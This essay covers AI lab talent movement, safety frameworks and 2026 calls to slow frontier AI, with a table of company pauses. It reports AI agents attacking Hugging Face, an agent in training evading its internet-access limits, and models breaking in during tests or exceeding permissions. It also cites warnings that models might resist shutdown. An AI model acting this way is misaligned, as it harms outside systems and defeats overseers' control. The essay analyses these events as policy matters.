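In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim Meta's technology chief called misleading. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted when Meta raised the offer to about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta made Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up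 Thinking Machines Lab, an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch declined the offer but joined Meta a few months later.

A researcher who refuses such an offer isn't necessarily acting on principle, since a start-up's founder may own shares that could become worth even more. Loyalty to a mission doesn't explain much of the movement between companies either. In January 2026 three members of Thinking Machines' founding team returned to OpenAI, their former employer (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) concludes that companies can buy researchers' time more easily than their lasting loyalty.

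The famous offers went to very few people, but ordinary staff also have large sums at stake. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. Companies usually hand over such shares in instalments, and an employee who leaves gives up those she has not yet earned. If a researcher receives shares worth $4 million, spread evenly over four years, and resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million, or $9 million if the company has tripled in value by then. Resigning therefore costs her more as the company succeeds, which may be when she finds its models most alarming.

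Money can also make leaving easier. After the company tripled in value, the same researcher would own vested shares worth $3 million. If she could sell them, she could live without a salary for a long time. Senior people are usually the richest, so pay is a weaker explanation of why they stay than of why a junior colleague with debts does.

A separate NDTV report in September said that Coxon left before his equity had vested. Nolan reports that Anthropic's planned share sale could come as early as mid-October, so it was then perhaps only weeks away. Someone interested mainly in money would probably have waited. That makes Coxon's stated reason for leaving more credible, though nobody has published how much he gave up.

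### How departures could change who is left

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave, and that they then can't help improve it from inside. If worried researchers are more likely to quit, a laboratory's staff could become less concerned about risk overall without anyone changing their mind.

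Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 300 of them are worried. In one year, 20% of the worried researchers (60) and 5% of the others (35) leave. The laboratory now has 905 researchers, of whom 240 are worried, so the worried share has fallen from 30% to 26.5%. If the same rates continued for two more years and the laboratory hired nobody, the share would fall to about 20%.

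A fairly small change of opinion among the researchers who stayed could cancel the effect. If the laboratory hired nobody and the resignations persuaded 32 of the 665 unworried researchers who stayed, fewer than one in twenty, the share of worried researchers would return to 30%. Hubinger's and Marks's posts don't show that Coxon changed anybody's mind, because both men already worked on safety, but they do show that a resignation can lead colleagues to speak publicly. Hiring is less likely to restore the share. If the laboratory replaced all 95 people who left, 60 of the new researchers (63%) would have to be worried, which is unlikely unless it recruits such people deliberately.

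Where people go also matters. If all 60 moved to a second laboratory that started out the same, the share of worried people there would rise from 30% to 34%, but the number of worried people in the industry would stay the same. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is an example. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks employment data, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than in the other direction. SignalFire didn't measure how worried they were, and some surely moved for better work or pay.

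To find out whether departures have this effect, someone would have to ask a laboratory's researchers how worried they are before any of them leave, because people who have already quit may remember more concern than they felt at the time. The survey would need to follow the same people every year, including those who stay, and record whether each departure was a resignation or a dismissal and where the person went. It would also have to cover new staff and record each person's seniority, because losing the head of a safety team changes decisions more than losing a recent graduate. An outside body would probably have to run it, since employees who sign public statements anonymously are unlikely to answer their employer frankly.

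The planned share sales offer a way to test whether unvested or unsellable equity keeps worried researchers in their jobs. If it does, their departure rate should rise once they can sell their shares, and by more than the rate among colleagues who aren't worried.

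## Whether stated concern has slowed the work, 2023 to 2026

Resignations and public letters make AI safer only if they lead someone, usually the companies, to act differently. No leading laboratory announced that it would comply with the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Competition also seemed to reduce the time for safety checks. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that people testing its newer models sometimes had only days. The companies wrote rules about when they would stop in future, but they did not pause.

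### How a company safety framework works

An AI company's safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make serious harm much more likely, such as giving someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The company tests its new models for these abilities. If a model has one, the company must add certain safeguards before going further. These might include filters that block dangerous requests. They might also include enough security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

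Testing for the ability is difficult because a model may answer biology questions as well as a specialist but still be little help to an amateur, who also needs equipment and practice. A trial with volunteers would be more informative, but it could take months, and by then the company may have a newer model. Companies sometimes add the safeguards because they cannot rule the ability out, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

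Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, says the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Other laboratories wrote frameworks too, and GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

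A promise like Anthropic's is one answer to the problem Oppenheimer described, because people decide how to respond to a danger before they have an exciting result in front of them or a product to sell. But the company chooses the thresholds, judges its own safeguards and can rewrite the policy.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, saying that version 3.0 drew on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The new version replaced the promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and published Risk Reports, with provision for outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves]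 to the mast".

This reasoning has some force, because if the most careful laboratory stops and the others do not, less careful companies will build the most capable models. The founders of several laboratories had used a similar argument to justify starting them.

Critics objected that the company would now decide for itself whether to continue. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) also describes this change. The newsletter Transformer, which called the revision "The end of voluntary pauses", reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But a promise to stop matters most when rivals are close, because a company far ahead risks little by waiting. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, too, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows.

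Anthropic never announced a halt under the old promise, so nobody can tell whether it would have kept it. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July, as many as the company issued in the policy's first twenty months. Some may be small corrections, but a rule that a company can revise every few weeks is much weaker than a law.

### The calls to slow down

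Anthropic still wanted a slowdown if everyone took part. On 4 June it proposed that the leading companies work out how to pause together, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports. It warned that AI was improving so fast that people might lose control of it.

"Pacing the Frontier", the laboratory employees' statement of July, similarly asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request but pointed out that it was for future mechanisms, not for slower work now.

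Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories by early August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI supported the statement cautiously, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reprinted in Mowshowitz).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to start slowing the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds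 of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators access to its systems similar to what its employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

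He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any significant way, so he thought studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. This is a reasonable point about experiments, but a pause could also have given regulators and the public time to catch up, however capable the models were.

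Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI, too, would give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

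The same month, more than twenty researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on how fast AI might come to automate its own development. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. When the paper was published, senior people inside the laboratories were already giving some of the same warnings as their best-known outside critics.

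### Zuckerberg and the White House

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in mid-September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The Indian news site ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent with that decision, since a company can hold back a faulty product while others carry on. But delaying one model's release does not help if the danger comes from the speed of the whole field, or if a model does damage inside the company before release.

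President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that opponents of a slowdown also fear that China would catch up and that markets would suffer. Amodei shares the worry about China, and under his plan American limits on chip exports would protect the US lead while American companies slowed down. Both sides therefore want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how much of its lead it can safely give up to take precautions.

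On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It set no limit on how fast the companies could develop AI, and no court could enforce it.

### What the companies stopped

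The two companies stopped or withheld a good deal in 2026, despite Transformer's headline. The table uses OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's post of 31 August, reports by Reuters and the Press Trust of India, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), and a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Astra is OpenAI's GPT-6 model, and Mythos is one of Anthropic's models.

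| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Worry about what the model could do | General release of Mythos | About four months | Release in June |
| OpenAI, July and August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Both |
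| OpenAI, 7 August | It could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Unclear | Limited release of Astra from 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Unclear for the outside tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent in training got round limits on its internet access | That run, then other work with its most capable models that involved tools | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Probably large training runs, by November |
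| OpenAI, late September | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI's September pause had probably ended by mid-November, because the company then arranged for the evaluation group METR to study its largest reinforcement learning run. METR could instead have been assessing old records, so this isn't certain. In November, Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

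### Concern or incidents?

Three of the seven stoppages followed incidents, at OpenAI in July and September and at Anthropic in the summer. In two others, for Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI acted on assessments of its own models, which is how a safety framework should work. Anthropic held back Mythos and postponed its next training run as precautions.

The companies' leaders had been worried for years before these events. But Axios quotes Altman as saying that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. Like Bengio when he tried ChatGPT, Altman was affected more by a frightening example than by an argument he already knew.

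But the attack alone did not force OpenAI to stop. A company that saw it as an ordinary security failure could have repaired its test environment and carried on training. The attack explains why OpenAI stopped in July and not a year earlier, but concern helps explain why it stopped at all.

Anthropic's November delay is the strongest evidence that concern can slow the work without an incident. According to Lotz, Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident or credible worry about one had prompted the delay. But he had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so the attack probably influenced him.

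### Competition, liability and reputation

Competition best explains why Anthropic kept releasing models. Tech Trenches notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Meanwhile, it postponed a training run that would not have produced anything to sell for months. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

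Liability is a good explanation for the pauses that followed attacks. If a company keeps running a system that has broken into somebody else's computers, it may have to pay for the next break-in, and a court would probably judge the company more harshly. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general cited 80 incidents of "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit came too late to cause the summer's pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have expected a similar suit as soon as they learned of the attack.

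Reputation may explain why companies announce their caution. Amodei revealed the six-week delay eleven days after Anthropic joined the stock market, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches admits that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much Amodei's essay contributed. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so nobody outside could check that it had moved. But the prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have led to legal penalties. The delay was probably real, even if Anthropic hoped to benefit from announcing it.

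The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation less well. If OpenAI had mainly wanted credit for being careful, it would presumably have announced the decision itself, but the public learned of it from a Wall Street Journal report about OpenAI's internal tests. Fear of liability could still explain the decision, as could a wish not to sell a product that exceeds its permissions.

### What Anthropic told investors

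Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue over false statements in it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of its 335 pages deal with risk. In SpaceX's prospectus, 38 of more than 250 pages do, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that they could improve too fast for the company to evaluate them and make them safe.

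These warnings show that Anthropic and its lawyers considered the danger serious enough to put in a legal document, so the company's stated concern is harder to dismiss as a slogan. They don't prove that anyone there was frightened. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue.

The filing also shows how strong the pressure to keep going is. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, the company would accept outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic had also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it was available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI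 risks to humanity*. Six weeks at that rate would cost more than $4 billion. Anthropic would have to keep paying during a delay, though it could use the computers for other work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's outside evaluators began work in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could remove narrowly defined passages, and METR could publicly object to a removal without revealing what the passage contained. Other groups had less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers needed permission to publish.

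OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo sent six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work.

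Those limits are considerable. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, saying that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

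Altman immediately copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators, which gives some support to Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the November programme does not provide the employee-like access Altman had pledged.

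OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly satisfies them. The programme is the clearest result of the accord by the end of November, though Altman had promised more before anyone signed it. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The companies still choose their own evaluators, and the accord gives the public no way to make them choose stricter ones.

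Amodei now wants Congress to pass a law that requires embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on speed, and leaves states free to go further. Mowshowitz supports much of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but expects that a reluctant company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Amodei calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, which would remove that reason.

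### How much slower?

Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

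Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day delay for each model hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that AI might need six more generations of models after recursive self-improvement takes off to reach an extreme level of capability. Delaying each by 14 days would add 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei fairly describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step, but even the proposed law would give safety researchers only about a year to a year and a half.

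The companies were also speeding up. In November METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data, begun before the embedded programme. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI contributed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended removing details from the report, saying they were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

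A company that works twice as fast as it did a year ago but stops completely for six weeks still makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its other work, so the delay probably slowed it less than a complete six-week stop would have. METR's data ended in late October, before the postponement could have had much effect, so they cannot show how fast Anthropic would have worked without it.
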